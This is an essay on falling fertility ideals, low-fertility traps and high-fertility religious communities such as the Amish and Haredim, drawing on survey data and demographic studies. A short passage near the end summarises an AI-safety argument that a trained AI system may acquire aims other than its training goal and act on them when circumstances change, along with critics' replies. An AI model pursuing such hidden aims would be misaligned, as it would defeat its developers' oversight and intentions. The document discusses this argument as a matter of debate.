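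Testa (2007), in *Childless Future?*, compared the two rounds for women aged 25 to 39. Across the 15 countries, the average ideal rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.24. Austria's hardly moved. Germany's jumped from 1.73 to 2.11, the largest increase of any country. Eurobarometer asked again in 2011, and Demography Subwiki's *Fertility norms in Europe* reproduces the results:

| Women aged 25–39 | 2001 | 2006 | 2011 |
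|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| Western Germany | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| Eastern Germany | 1.74 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| Italy | 2.11 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| Spain | 2.21 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Greece | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| France | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.49 |

Testa doubted that German women had changed their minds so much in five years. The 2006 interviewers began this part of the questionnaire by asking how to deal with a possible shortage of workers, which may have made people think of children as useful to society. German newspapers and broadcasters had also been debating childlessness and portraying childless families unfavourably. But other German surveys showed no such rise in ideals.

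The makeup of the sample had also changed. In western Germany, 38 percent of the women interviewed in 2001 had no children, compared with 23 percent in 2006, and childless women are the most likely to say that having no children is ideal. But in eastern Germany the average ideal number of children rose even though the childless share also rose. Testa also looked at the total number of children that western German women expected to have. It was higher in 2006 only because the women in that sample already had more children. The number of further children they planned had fallen slightly.

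These doubts apply to the 2001 figure too. It came from the same kind of small sample, and in western Germany it differs from the other two. The 2011 round included only 156 German women in this age group, 67 of them in the east, so chance alone could easily move an average by 0.1 or more. So one of the two countries that inspired the hypothesis may never have had an average ideal as low as 1.7.

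The Austrian finding is more secure. Three separate samples gave average ideals between 1.69 and 1.79, and OECD's *Ideal and actual number of children* (2016) notes that in 2011 Austrian ideals were below replacement level among men and women in every age group it examined, up to age 64. But the ideal stayed low without falling further. It was almost as low among women aged 40 to 54, at 1.83. Most of these women were born before births dropped in the 1970s, so being surrounded by small families in early childhood is unlikely to explain their answers. Some may have lowered their stated ideal to match the number of children they had.

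Italy and Spain fit the hypothesis better, because both had lower family size ideals in 2011 than in 2001, after years of very low fertility. But the change between 2001 and 2006 was not statistically significant in either country. *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe* (Testa 2015) also reports nearly the same Italian figures for 2006 and 2011 once other age groups are included.

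After 2006, the ideal number of children fell most clearly in Greece, where the decline took only five years. The financial crisis had hit Greece harder than almost any other European country. Testa found that ideals declined while the number of children people actually had stayed the same, which narrowed the gap between the two by 0.2 to 0.4 of a child. Because families had not shrunk, Greeks cannot have learned their lower ideals from seeing smaller ones. Hardship or fear of it probably lowered the ideals directly.

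### How strong is the pull towards two?

Ideals in the 15 countries as a whole remained stable between 2001 and 2011, although they have fallen in several rich countries since about 2012. In *Two Is Best?*, Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014) analysed 168 surveys of women in 37 European countries between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women considered two children ideal, and the share was similar in every part of Europe. Countries where women used to want more had moved towards two. They also found a gradual shift towards one child, but saw the average ideal fall below 1.9 only in eastern Germany.

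Fertility had been below replacement in much of Europe since the 1970s, and most women still wanted two children. This is weaker evidence for the pull than it looks, because almost all of the movement was from above two down to two, and ideals on their way to one would also pass through two. A country where the ideal had dropped clearly below two and then recovered without outside help would be better evidence. Austria's ideal had not recovered by 2011, but western Germany's did recover if the 2001 figure was correct. China's average ideal also rose, but the government was relaxing its birth limits over the same years.

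People may also say "two" because it is the normal answer. In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch used a survey experiment and found that young American women had no strong preference for two children when they took work, money and family demands into account. A norm this weak could keep survey answers close to two for decades and have little effect on births. In the model, this would appear as a growing gap between the ideal and actual number of children.

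Lutz and colleagues considered whether human nature might counteract the trap more strongly. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, which was enough to produce children until contraception separated the two. Having children now depends on what people want and on what others expect of them, and both can change. Lutz and colleagues left open the possibility that people, or at least women, also have an inborn urge to care for children that would keep the desired number from falling very far, though one child might satisfy it. Family influence could also work against the trap, since people who grow up in large families tend to want more children themselves.

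In a 2020 essay, Lutz again treated ideals as central, arguing that future fertility will depend on how ideal family size changes and on people's ability to achieve it. This claim is easier to defend than the trap hypothesis because it would still hold if ideals rose.

### German births since 2006

The idea of a low-fertility trap began with an observation about birth rates rather than fertility ideals. In 2005 the demographer Peter McDonald observed that some low-fertility countries had kept their rate above 1.5 children per woman, while others had fallen below 1.5 and stayed there. He inferred that staying above this level is easier than climbing back to it. Lutz and colleagues adopted the idea without committing to a specific threshold.

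Germany has since risen above the threshold, which shows that a country can escape the trap, but it soon fell back below. According to Evangelical Focus' *Birth rate in Germany falls to lowest level in 30 years* (2026), its total fertility rate reached 1.61, then fell to 1.32 over five years. Statement's *German Fertility Rate Falls to Lowest Level Since 2006* (2026) dates the start of that fall to 2022.

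Immigration accounts for part of the rise, because hundreds of thousands of migrants and asylum seekers arrived between 2014 and 2021, and foreign women in Germany have more children than German women (an average of 1.78 compared with 1.20 in 2025). The rate for German citizens had already dropped by 2024 to a level last seen 30 years earlier, according to Destatis' *Decline in fertility rate slowed significantly in 2024* (2025). Foreign women's rate has been falling as well, since 2017.

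Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence about the second loop. Young people need a whole childhood to absorb the family size around them, but the German rate dropped by almost a fifth in about four years. Yearly rates also depend on when women have children. If many women put off a first child from 28 to 31, the rate falls for several years and recovers when the postponed babies arrive, even if each woman eventually has as many children as she would have had anyway.

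Completed family size avoids this problem. Women in Germany born in 1976 had an average of 1.58 children. They were about 25 in 2001 and were the youngest members of the group whose average ideal was 1.73. If that figure was right, they ended up about 0.15 below their ideal. With a still at 0.3, the model predicts that this gap would lower the next generation's ideal by less than 0.05. If the 2006 figure of 2.11 is closer to the truth, the gap was about half a child, and the model predicts a much larger drop. Doubts about the 2001 survey therefore affect both the starting point of the hypothesis and the expected size of its effect.

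### The three questions

Austrians probably want fewer children than earlier generations did. In 2011, women over 55 gave an average ideal of 2.15 children, compared with 1.79 among those aged 25 to 39, although the older women may partly have been describing the families they had. Surveys in Germany disagree too much to show whether the same is true there. Nobody knows whether young Austrians would want more children if they had the rents, wages and working lives of the 1960s. The Greek decline suggests that some people's ideals would change with their circumstances, in which case their underlying values may have stayed the same.

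The evidence that small families caused the change is thin. In Europe it consists mainly of differences between regions in a single year, and later surveys did not show the continuing fall that the hypothesis led people to expect. The best evidence still concerns China's only children, although sibling studies in Sweden and Norway gave mixed results.

If the second loop does exist, the answer to the third question is yes, and more directly than in the other cases. The condition that changes young people's wishes is the size of older people's families, which those people chose without trying to influence anyone. Family size would also be a misleading guide to what older people wanted. Suppose a couple wanted three children but stopped at one because they could not afford a larger flat. Their neighbours' children see only a family with one child and cannot tell that the couple wanted more.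 They may grow up thinking one child is normal, and still think so when they can afford a larger flat themselves.

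## Falling ideals in rich countries since 2010

Ideal family size held steady in western Europe as a whole between 2001 and 2011. Since then, both births and ideals have fallen in many rich countries, including some that give parents a great deal of help. In the Nordic countries, which demographers long thought of as good places to have children, total fertility rates reached record lows in 2023 or 2024, of 1.43 in Sweden, 1.40 in Norway and 1.25 in Finland (Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli, *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, 2026). The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (Eurostat, *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions*, 2026).

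Finland's rate has since recovered slightly, reaching 1.36 in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Syntyvyys nousi edelleen* (2026), a bulletin from the national statistics office, Tilastokeskus. Immigrants contributed little to this rise, unlike Germany's earlier one, because the rate rose among Finnish and Swedish speakers and hardly changed among speakers of other languages.

### Fewer people becoming parents

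In the historical transition, couples had several children and then stopped sooner than their parents had. In Sweden the recent fall comes entirely from fewer people having a first child. Andersson (2026), in *From relatively high to declining fertility rates*, finds that people who become parents have a second and third child about as often as before. First births fell by similar amounts among richer and poorer people and across types of neighbourhood, and Andersson could not link the fall to a worsening economy. Swedes still move in with partners as readily as before, but these couples are less likely to marry or have a child.

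Andersson concludes that the usual economic and social factors no longer explain what childless couples do. He points instead to worries about the future and unrealistic pictures of an ideal life on social media, though he says it is hard to determine how either affects a couple's decision. He looks beyond Sweden mainly because births fell at about the same time in almost all high- and middle-income countries, whatever their family policies. This similar timing makes a shared cause likely but doesn't show what it is.

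Births can fall without people wanting fewer children. The US fertility rate fell to 1.6 in 2024. In *Declining Birth Rates in the US*, Hotchkiss and Partey (2026) compared women of different generations at the same ages and found that the desire to have children had dropped sharply only in Generation Z, the youngest group. Medical difficulty in having children had increased among all women since the baby boomers, so part of the US decline seems to come from a physical constraint.

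### Attitudes that changed

Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, studied whether changing attitudes could explain why people report wanting fewer children. They used two cross-national surveys of attitudes and fertility preferences, each carried out twice about ten years apart. Between 2012 and 2022, the average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share of people intending to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 percent.

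Intentions therefore fell by a quarter and ideals by less than 5 percent. Postponement may explain some of the difference, since people who put off a first child may no longer intend to have one within three years but still want two eventually.

The researchers then decomposed each decline, dividing it among several possible causes. This method usually multiplies the change in an attitude by the strength of its association with the outcome. Suppose the share of people who think a fulfilled life requires children falls from 60 to 40 percent, and people who think so are 15 percentage points more likely to intend to have a child soon. The change in this attitude would then account for 3 points (20 percent of 15) of the 7-point fall in intentions.

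Three attitudes contributed most:

- More people see children as interfering with their parents' freedom.
- More people approve of mothers of young children having jobs. This explained a much larger share of the decline among people with higher education.
- Fewer people think a fulfilled life requires children, whether for a woman or for a man. This attitude changed the most, and it contributed most to the fall in intentions, especially among less educated women.

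Changes in how couples divide housework, and growing conflict between work and family, contributed little.

The method is better at ruling out causes than at establishing them. An attitude that barely changed, or that has little to do with wanting children, cannot explain much of the decline. But a woman who has decided against children for other reasons may come to believe that nobody needs them for a fulfilled life. High rents could also make a woman both less willing to have a child and more conscious of the freedom she would lose. In either case, the method would overstate how much the attitude reduced intentions to have children.

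### Values that stayed the same

The best-known theory linking values to low fertility is the second demographic transition, which Ron Lesthaeghe and the Dutch demographer Dirk van de Kaa developed. They argued that people who grew up in the security of the postwar decades worried less about material needs and cared more about autonomy and self-expression. These people therefore married later or not at all, used contraception more and put off having children. Educated people changed first and others followed. If the theory is right, it describes a very pure case of endogenous value change, because parents who wanted security built the prosperity that led their children to want other things.

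Lindström and colleagues tested whether such a shift in values could explain the decline since 2010. They used the European Social Survey, which repeatedly asks new samples of people the same questions about values. Their data cover 33,642 native-born women aged 20 to 39 in 17 western European countries, interviewed between 2002 and 2022.

The survey describes imaginary people, such as a woman who looks for adventure or one who follows her family's customs, and asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each. Twelve of the 21 descriptions measure two broad values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined. "Openness to change" covers pleasure, novelty and independence, and "conservation" covers security, tradition and conformity. Some people say they resemble everybody, so the researchers subtracted each woman's average answer from her scores. For example, a woman who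 averages 4 overall and 5 on the conservation items gets a conservation score of 1.

These scores strongly predicted who had children. Among women in their thirties, 18 percent of those near the bottom of the openness scale were childless, compared with 39 percent of those near the top. Becoming a mother may make women more traditional, which would exaggerate the link. But in the two survey rounds that included questions about plans, women who scored higher on openness were less likely to intend to have a child, so values seem to matter before women become mothers.

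Yet the average scores hardly moved while childlessness rose:

| Women without children | 2002–2005 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 74% | 83% |
| Aged 30–39 | 24% | 34% |

Among women in their thirties, average conservation scores fell by less than 0.1. A score one point lower was associated with about a 10 percentage point higher chance of being childless, so even a drop of 0.1 would account for only about 1 percentage point of the 10-point rise in childlessness.

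Southern Europe is a partial exception. Openness rose there by 0.22 among women in their thirties, which by the same arithmetic could account for about two points of extra childlessness. But the links between these values and motherhood also weakened there, which would reduce that small effect.

Differences by education also fit the theory poorly. Childlessness within educational groups rose clearly only among the least educated women in their thirties, who hold the most traditional values. Finnish fertility rates also do not fit a trend led by educated women. In 2025 the total fertility rate among women born in Finland was 0.89 for the least educated and 1.83 for the most educated, according to Statistics Finland's *Slight rise in the birth rate among highly educated in 2025* (2026).

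The study cannot rule out an earlier change. If western Europeans came to care more about autonomy between 1960 and 2000, a survey that began in 2002 would have missed it, and the effects on births might have taken decades to appear. The data also end too early to include many women of Generation Z.

### How both studies can be right

A woman can value her independence as much as her mother did and still have a different attitude to having children. Her mother may have had a dull job and childless friends whom the neighbours pitied. The daughter has work she likes and friends who travel, and she expects that being a good parent now means giving up weekends to activities such as swimming lessons. Her desire for independence therefore gives her a strong reason to avoid having children, while her mother's gave her little reason to.

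In the European Social Survey, attitudes to the timing of parenthood changed while broad values did not. Lazzari, Compans and Beaujouan (2024) compared two rounds of the survey in 21 countries and found that opinion about the best age to have children shifted towards later parenthood between 2006–07 and 2018–19.

Lindström and colleagues argue that people form attitudes to family life partly from what seems possible in their own circumstances, which makes those attitudes hard to use as evidence of values. Some of what Fernández and colleagues measured may therefore be a response to constraints.

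This way of reconciling the studies faces an objection. If having children now means giving up more freedom, women who care most about freedom should have been put off most, and openness should have become a stronger predictor of childlessness. Lindström and colleagues looked for this change but found the link about as strong as before in western Europe as a whole.

The third attitude offers a possible answer. If fewer people think a fulfilled life requires children, women who follow custom lose a reason to have them. This would weaken the link between values and motherhood, and could cancel out the strengthening caused by the growing loss of freedom. In the following example, with invented numbers, each woman's score for having a child is 10 for the pleasure of it, plus her weight on custom times the strength of the custom of having children, minus her weight on freedom times the freedom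 lost by having a child. Between the two dates, the strength of the custom falls from 4 to 3 and the freedom lost rises from 2 to 3.

| | Independent woman | Traditional woman |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on freedom | 7 | 3 |
| Weight on custom | 3 | 7 |
| Score for having a child, earlier | 8 | 32 |
| Score for having a child, later | −2 | 22 |

Both scores fall by 10, even though neither woman's weights changed. If the loss of freedom alone had increased, the independent woman's score would have fallen by 7 and the traditional woman's by 3. Real women also differ in health, money and partners, so lower scores would mean more childlessness in both groups.

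Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits one result that the two studies share. Fernández and colleagues found that the belief about fulfilment mattered most among less educated women, the group in which Lindström and colleagues found the clearest rise in childlessness.

### Shifting priorities

In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) reach a similar view by studying birth cohorts. They argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life as each new generation has faced different expectations about work, parenting and gender, and has had more ways to spend its time and money. Their model extends Becker's by letting each generation's norms and circumstances affect how its members weigh children against everything else. They call the result "shifting priorities", which they distinguish from both a simple change in preferences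 and a direct response to prices. One implication is that modest payments to parents are unlikely to raise births much.

The term "priorities" does not distinguish a change in tastes from a change in circumstances, which is the distinction that matters most here. A man who chooses travel over a second child may care more about travel than his father did, or he may have the same tastes and cheaper flights.

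*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) surveyed nearly 8,000 Americans aged 25 to 45 in the summer of 2026. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary lives, which randomly included or left out each of five things: a fulfilling relationship, children, a fulfilling career, ample money and a home of one's own. Never-married, childless respondents aged 25 to 34 thought children added much less to a satisfying life than any of the other four. They thought children made life worse for someone without a fulfilling relationship.

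One survey cannot show that these rankings have shifted, since nobody asked the same questions in 1990. Parents in the survey who were or had been married thought children made life better. This may be because people who like children are more likely to have them, or because having children changes what people value.

### Wanting more children than one has

The fall in ideals since 2012 is small compared with the gap that already existed between ideal and actual family size. People in the surveys that Fernández and colleagues used still wanted 2.31 children on average in 2022, while most rich countries had total fertility rates below 1.5. Yearly rates exaggerate the gap when people are postponing births, but many never have the children they postponed. In a Norwegian survey described in Kilden's *Fewer young women want children* (2025), people wanted more than two children on average, and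 most wanted more than they had. This was true even of the oldest participants, few of whom could still expect another child.

In 2025 UNFPA, the United Nations' population agency, used its own survey to argue that obstacles prevent people from having the families they want, and called for measures such as fertility care. The columnist Matthew Parris, writing in The Spectator, objected that the survey had recorded only the reasons people give, and that someone who dislikes the work of raising children may find it easier to blame a lack of support than to admit this. This objection is fair, and it may apply to stated ideals too. He also argued that African women have more children than Swedish women without better family leave or more supportive partners. This is less convincing, because African women also want far more children. UNFPA's argument is about why people have fewer children than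 they want, such as Swedes who want two and have one, so it doesn't have to explain why Swedes want fewer children than African women do.

Disagreement between partners could be one such obstacle. VoxEU, an economics website, cites research by Matthias Doepke and Fabian Kindermann showing that couples are likely to have another child only if both partners want one. A mother who expects to do most of the childcare is less likely to agree.

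In *The Downside of Fertility*, the economist Claudia Goldin (2025) uses this problem to explain low fertility. In her model, a woman with a degree can earn more than one without, but if she has a child, she keeps this advantage only if the father shares the care. She cannot tell beforehand whether he will be a dependable "dad" or a disappointing "dud". Suppose a graduate job pays 60, an ordinary job pays 40, and having a child is worth 6 to her. If nine men in ten are dependable, her expected loss of earnings is 2 (a one-in-ten chance of losing 20), and she has the child. If only half are, the expected loss is 10, and she does not have the child, although she wants one just as much.

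In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, Goldin (2024) argues that births have fallen mainly because women have gained more control over their lives, but that births fall furthest where men do not adapt. She argues that this is why fertility dropped so low in countries that grew rich suddenly, where traditions changed more slowly than the economy.

Goldin's account mainly concerns the period from the 1970s to the early 2000s. It fits the Nordic decline since 2010 less well, because men and women there were already relatively equal at home and at work. Kearney and colleagues also found limited support among young, unmarried Americans for the idea that conflict over gender roles is a main reason for not marrying, although such conflicts may become obvious only once a couple has a child. Fernández and colleagues' finding that housework contributed little is easier to reconcile with Goldin's account,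 because they were explaining how many children people want, whereas an undependable father can stop a woman from having a child she still wants.

### South Korea's childcare norms

Xi and Zhou (2025), in *The Fertility Race Between Technology and Social Norms*, model how childcare norms could have lowered births in South Korea, which grew rich quickly. As jobs moved into services and women's pay improved, families would have gained if fathers had done more childcare. But fathers who did so faced disapproval, so mothers kept doing most of it and gave up more income for each child.

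In this model the norm is an average of everyone's opinions, and people's opinions depend partly on how they divided childcare. Older people who left childcare to mothers are slow to approve of other arrangements. When births fall, each new generation is smaller, so its opinions count for less in the average.

Xi and Zhou fitted the model to South Korean data from 1999 to 2014 and used it to compare two policies. In the model, subsidizing mothers' childcare raised births more at first, but subsidizing fathers' childcare raised them much more in the long run, because it got fathers to do more childcare and so changed what people considered normal. The model assumes that men and women have the same preferences and that norms form in this way, so it shows how slowly changing norms could lower births, but not how much they did.

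It also predicts that births will recover as norms catch up with the economy. South Korean births did start rising in 2024, and by September 2026 they had risen for 27 months in a row. The total fertility rate for the third quarter was 0.9, up from 0.81 a year before, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The government credits more marriages, a larger number of people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. A larger number of people in their thirties would not by itself raise the number of births per woman, only the total. It is too early to tell whether norms have changed or couples are having children they had postponed. Marriages fell in August and September 2026, though officials think some couples were waiting for payments to newlyweds that start in 2027.

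### The three questions

People in rich countries say they want slightly fewer children than they did in 2012, and far fewer plan to have one soon. The broad values that best predict motherhood have hardly changed. Some of the new attitudes might reverse if, for example, cheaper childcare or shorter working hours persuaded people that children would limit their freedom less than they feared. The belief that a fulfilled life doesn't require children is more likely to last, because it can come from seeing contented childless friends and doesn't depend on how much money or freedom children would take.

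It is unclear which conditions caused these changes. Births fell in many countries at once, so researchers have no equivalent of the Brazilian towns that received television at different times. More years of education probably delayed motherhood, but Lindström and colleagues found no sign that it did so by changing women's values.

Earlier values helped create many of the conditions in which young adults now decide whether to have children. Goldin notes that improvements in women's education, employment and reproductive rights often came before births fell, and people had campaigned for these so that women could run their own lives. Sweden designed its parental leave and childcare to let women combine children with a job, and for years this probably helped keep births relatively high. Past choices can also slow change. In Xi and Zhou's model, Koreans who once left childcare to mothers still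 disapprove of fathers who do more, which makes children more of a burden for their own daughters.

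## Communities that kept large families

Two religious communities in rich countries still average about six children per woman. The Old Order Amish are Christians of German descent who live in rural North America, travel by horse and buggy, and restrict phones and other technology at home. Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, make up about one in eight Israelis and live by a strict reading of Jewish law. Both groups use modern medicine and trade in the wider economy, yet their families have stayed large for decades, so good hospitals and a rich economy are not enough to bring small families.

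### Amish families

North America had 421,200 Amish in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, and their number doubles about every 20 years. Almost none of this growth comes from converts. In an interview published by Penn State, the population researcher Cory Anderson reports finding only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. About 85 percent of people born Amish stay, and the share who leave seems to have fallen recently.

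Few American surveys record who is Amish. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) therefore used Census Bureau surveys to find women who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish, at home. It compared them with women listed in the Amish's own household directories. Both sources gave a total fertility rate of just over six.

That rate has changed little since 2000. It rose and then fell among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, but rose among speakers of Germanic languages with no phone at home, who probably belong to stricter groups. Older records show a clearer decline. Lyman Stone's essay *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) describes community records from Geauga, Ohio, where women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children and later women had fewer. *Toward a Jungian theory of Amish fertility?* (2018),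 a Marginal Revolution post, adds that births there fell about as much as in the United States as a whole, and at about the same times. Whatever lowers births elsewhere evidently affects the Amish too, but they started from a far higher level.

The strictest groups may not limit births at all. A woman married throughout her childbearing years would have about 11 children at the rates Stone and colleagues found among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without phones. The sample is small but shows no sign of couples stopping at a chosen number. In the directories, which leave out many of the strictest congregations, the figure is about seven, and some couples may have begun to use birth control. In Coale's terms, family size may still be a matter of conscious choice for only some Amish.

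Several customs keep Amish families large. The Amish marry at about 21 and use little contraception. They restrict smartphones and mass media, so children mostly see families like their own, and many congregations shun people who leave. They also avoid higher education, which keeps down the cost per child, a major factor in Becker's model. Farm work for children seems to matter less than one might expect. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that a shrinking share of Amish men there farm, yet their families have not become smaller.

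### Haredi families in Israel

Haredi families were once smaller. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) uses government records to trace births since 1955 in the three main Haredi streams. The Hasidic and Litvak streams began in eastern Europe, while the Sephardic stream has its roots in North Africa and the Middle East.

| Births per woman | 1955 | Peak or low, 2000–2005 | 2023 |
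|---|---|---|---|
| All Haredim | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Hasidic | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Litvak | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Sephardic | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Non-Haredi Jews | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Births in the Hasidic and Litvak streams of Haredi Jews seem to have nearly doubled while Israel was growing richer, so their large families are not simply left over from before the demographic transition. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to a stronger religious emphasis on large families and to the "society of learners", the ideal that men devote themselves to religious study. An algorithm identified Haredi families from clues such as where people live and which schools they attend, and it is probably less reliable for the 1950s.

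Haredim also marry early. Only 9 percent of those aged 25 to 29 are single, compared with 64 percent of other Israeli Jews. Parents often help a couple buy a flat around the time of the wedding, so young people don't have to delay marriage until they can afford one. According to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025), most Haredi children attend separate schools, and only 16 percent of boys take any of the exams that lead to university.

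Women's employment has had a smaller effect on fertility among Haredim than in most places. Just over half of Haredi women had jobs in 2002 and 81 percent do now, but Cahaner and Malach found that fertility fell only from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–05 to 6.5 in 2021–23. They count more people as Haredi than Regev and Miletzky do, and their fertility figures are slightly higher. Israel's Arab citizens had more children than Haredim in the 1970s, with 6.2 per woman in 1973, but now have 2.6. Regev and Miletzky attribute that fall largely to women's education and employment. Similar changes among Haredi women came with a much smaller drop in fertility, perhaps because the community kept its schools and marriage customs.

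Money still matters to Haredi couples. Births began falling soon after 2003, and Regev and Miletzky suggest that cuts in child allowances were one reason. Housing has become much more expensive, and the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from about 46 percent in 2014 to about 35 percent in 2024. Fertility has held steady since 2020, at its lowest level in four decades.

### The case for a recovery in births

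Some researchers expect communities that kept large families to reverse the worldwide fall in births. People who want many children have more of them, and if those children grow up to want the same, each generation will contain more such people. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann applied this reasoning to religious groups in his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* The reasoning holds whether parents pass on the wish for many children through teaching or genes.

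Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put numbers on the genetic version. Studies of twins and other relatives in modern populations suggest that genetic differences account for 20 to 40 percent of the variation in how many children people have. These genes might affect personality or health as well as the wish for children. Collins and Page calculated the change in fertility from one generation to the next as

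change = h² × (θ − f)

where h² is this genetic share, f is the average number of children per woman and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, they average two, but their four children come from families averaging 2.5.

Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts, which makes θ equal to f + 1. With h² at 0.3, fertility then rises by 0.3 children every generation, whatever its starting level. By the end of the century, fertility would reach 2.46 children per woman in Europe, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations' method, and 2.21 worldwide, compared with 1.82.

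Births in Europe have so far fallen, not risen as Collins and Page projected. They acknowledged this could happen, because their model assumes no new ways of life that lower births. The genetic share can also change with circumstances. Among Danish women it was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it, so a figure measured today may not hold for the next eighty years.

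### How many children have to stay

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) reply that a group with many children can still shrink if too many of those children leave. It shrinks when the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of children who keep their parents' ways, is less than one.

Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a group whose couples have four children each, while all other couples have 1.6. Suppose also that every child survives, nobody joins the group, and children who leave it have 1.6 children per couple, like the majority. An average of two children per couple must stay to replace their parents, so the group grows if more than half of its children stay and shrinks if fewer do.

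| Share who stay | Group after 5 generations | Whole population | Group after 10 generations | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 142 | 513 | 2,016 | 2,794 |
| 60% | 25 | 393 | 62 | 290 |
| 50% | 10 | 368 | 10 | 161 |
| 40% | 3 | 352 | 1 | 123 |

Even if 85 percent stay, the total population falls by almost half before the group's growth makes up for the majority's decline. If 60 percent stay, the group grows from the start, but the total population shrinks for nine generations, or well over two centuries.

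About 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community, a rate close to that of the Amish. At that rate, either group would keep growing until its fertility fell below about 2.5 children per woman (the replacement level of 2.1 divided by the share who stay), and both are far above that threshold. Their growth therefore depends more on whether they continue to have large families than on how many of their children stay.

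Arenberg and colleagues doubt that high-fertility groups in general will keep having large families. They studied 48 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two. In India it fell in each of 16 groups defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed fertility fell by about 20 percent among both religious and other women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. These findings don't show that Amish fertility will fall too, since the Amish have kept large families through a century in which nearly everyone around them stopped having them.

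Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from Arenberg and colleagues. In their model, parents put effort into passing on their culture, and groups that have many children and keep most of them in the group become a larger share of the population until the total grows again. Arenberg and colleagues would accept that arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether any sizeable group will keep both its fertility and its retention high for long enough.

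Small changes in fertility and in how many people leave can greatly alter forecasts of the Haredi share of Israel's population. Israel's statistics office once projected 32 percent by 2065. Regev and Miletzky, who allow for people leaving, expect about 23 percent if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman and 18 percent if it averages 5. Growth could also weaken the conditions that support it. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households, so allowances and support for religious students will be harder to fund as the Haredi share rises. The Amish need land, and they founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find affordable farms. Even if their population kept doubling every 20 years, it would take about 160 years to pass 100 million.

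### When daughters did not follow their mothers

Family size has not always passed from parents to children. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, compared the number of siblings and the number of children of more than 580,000 women in 40 developing countries. In the most recent generations, women from large families had slightly more children than other women. In earlier generations the link was weaker, and in many countries it was negative. Bolivian women born between 1945 and 1954 had the same number of children by age 25 however many siblings they had. Among those born between 1975 and 1983, each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children.

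Vogl explains the change through education. Before the transition, better-off parents had the most children and also sent them to school for longer. When the transition began, educated women were the first to have small families, so daughters from some of the largest families had the fewest children. Later, educated parents had small families and educated daughters, so the link between a woman's number of siblings and her number of children became positive.

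Larger families contribute more children to the next generation. Vogl estimates that once fertility is below three, this raises the average by about 4 percent, for example from 2.4 to 2.5. The effect is much weaker than the one in Collins and Page's model, but the estimate comes from poorer countries, so it may understate the effect in rich ones.

Even among the Amish, large families may depend more on the community than on each couple's parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study of couples who married in Ohio and Indiana between 1820 and 1879. The correlation between the number of children they had and the number of siblings they grew up with was below 0.1. A commenter on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that the people who stay Amish may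 be those most inclined to conform, rather than those who most want children. If so, a change in the community's norm could lower births quickly.

### A different argument from evolution

Writers on AI safety, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, draw another lesson from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, because they evolved to want things like sex and affection more than descendants as such. These writers argue by analogy that an AI system trained towards one goal may end up with other aims and act on them when its circumstances change. Critics such as Quintin Pope reply that the two processes are too different for this inference. Selection acted on genes and could not correct what each person learned in a lifetime, whereas developers adjust a system's learned behaviour directly and choose what it learns from. Other critics point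 out that humans number eight billion, which makes them an odd example of a species failing to reproduce. Contraception shows that a gap can open between what a process selects for and what the resulting creatures want, but not how likely such a gap is in AI. Collins and Page's argument concerns a later stage, in which people who want children for their own sake become more common and the gap narrows again.

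### The three questions

Most Amish and Haredi couples probably still want larger families than their neighbours do, though the evidence comes from how many children they have, not from asking them what they want. The strictest Amish may have no particular number in mind. Couples in the Hasidic and Litvak streams may have come to want larger families between the 1950s and the early 2000s. It is unclear how much of that increase would have happened without state support.

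Outside conditions had some influence on family size. Haredi births fell as allowances shrank and housing costs rose, and Amish births in Ohio followed the national trend. But medicine, markets and women's jobs did not produce small families where the community controlled schooling and marriage and could make leaving difficult. The same conditions can therefore affect family size very differently depending on a community's institutions.

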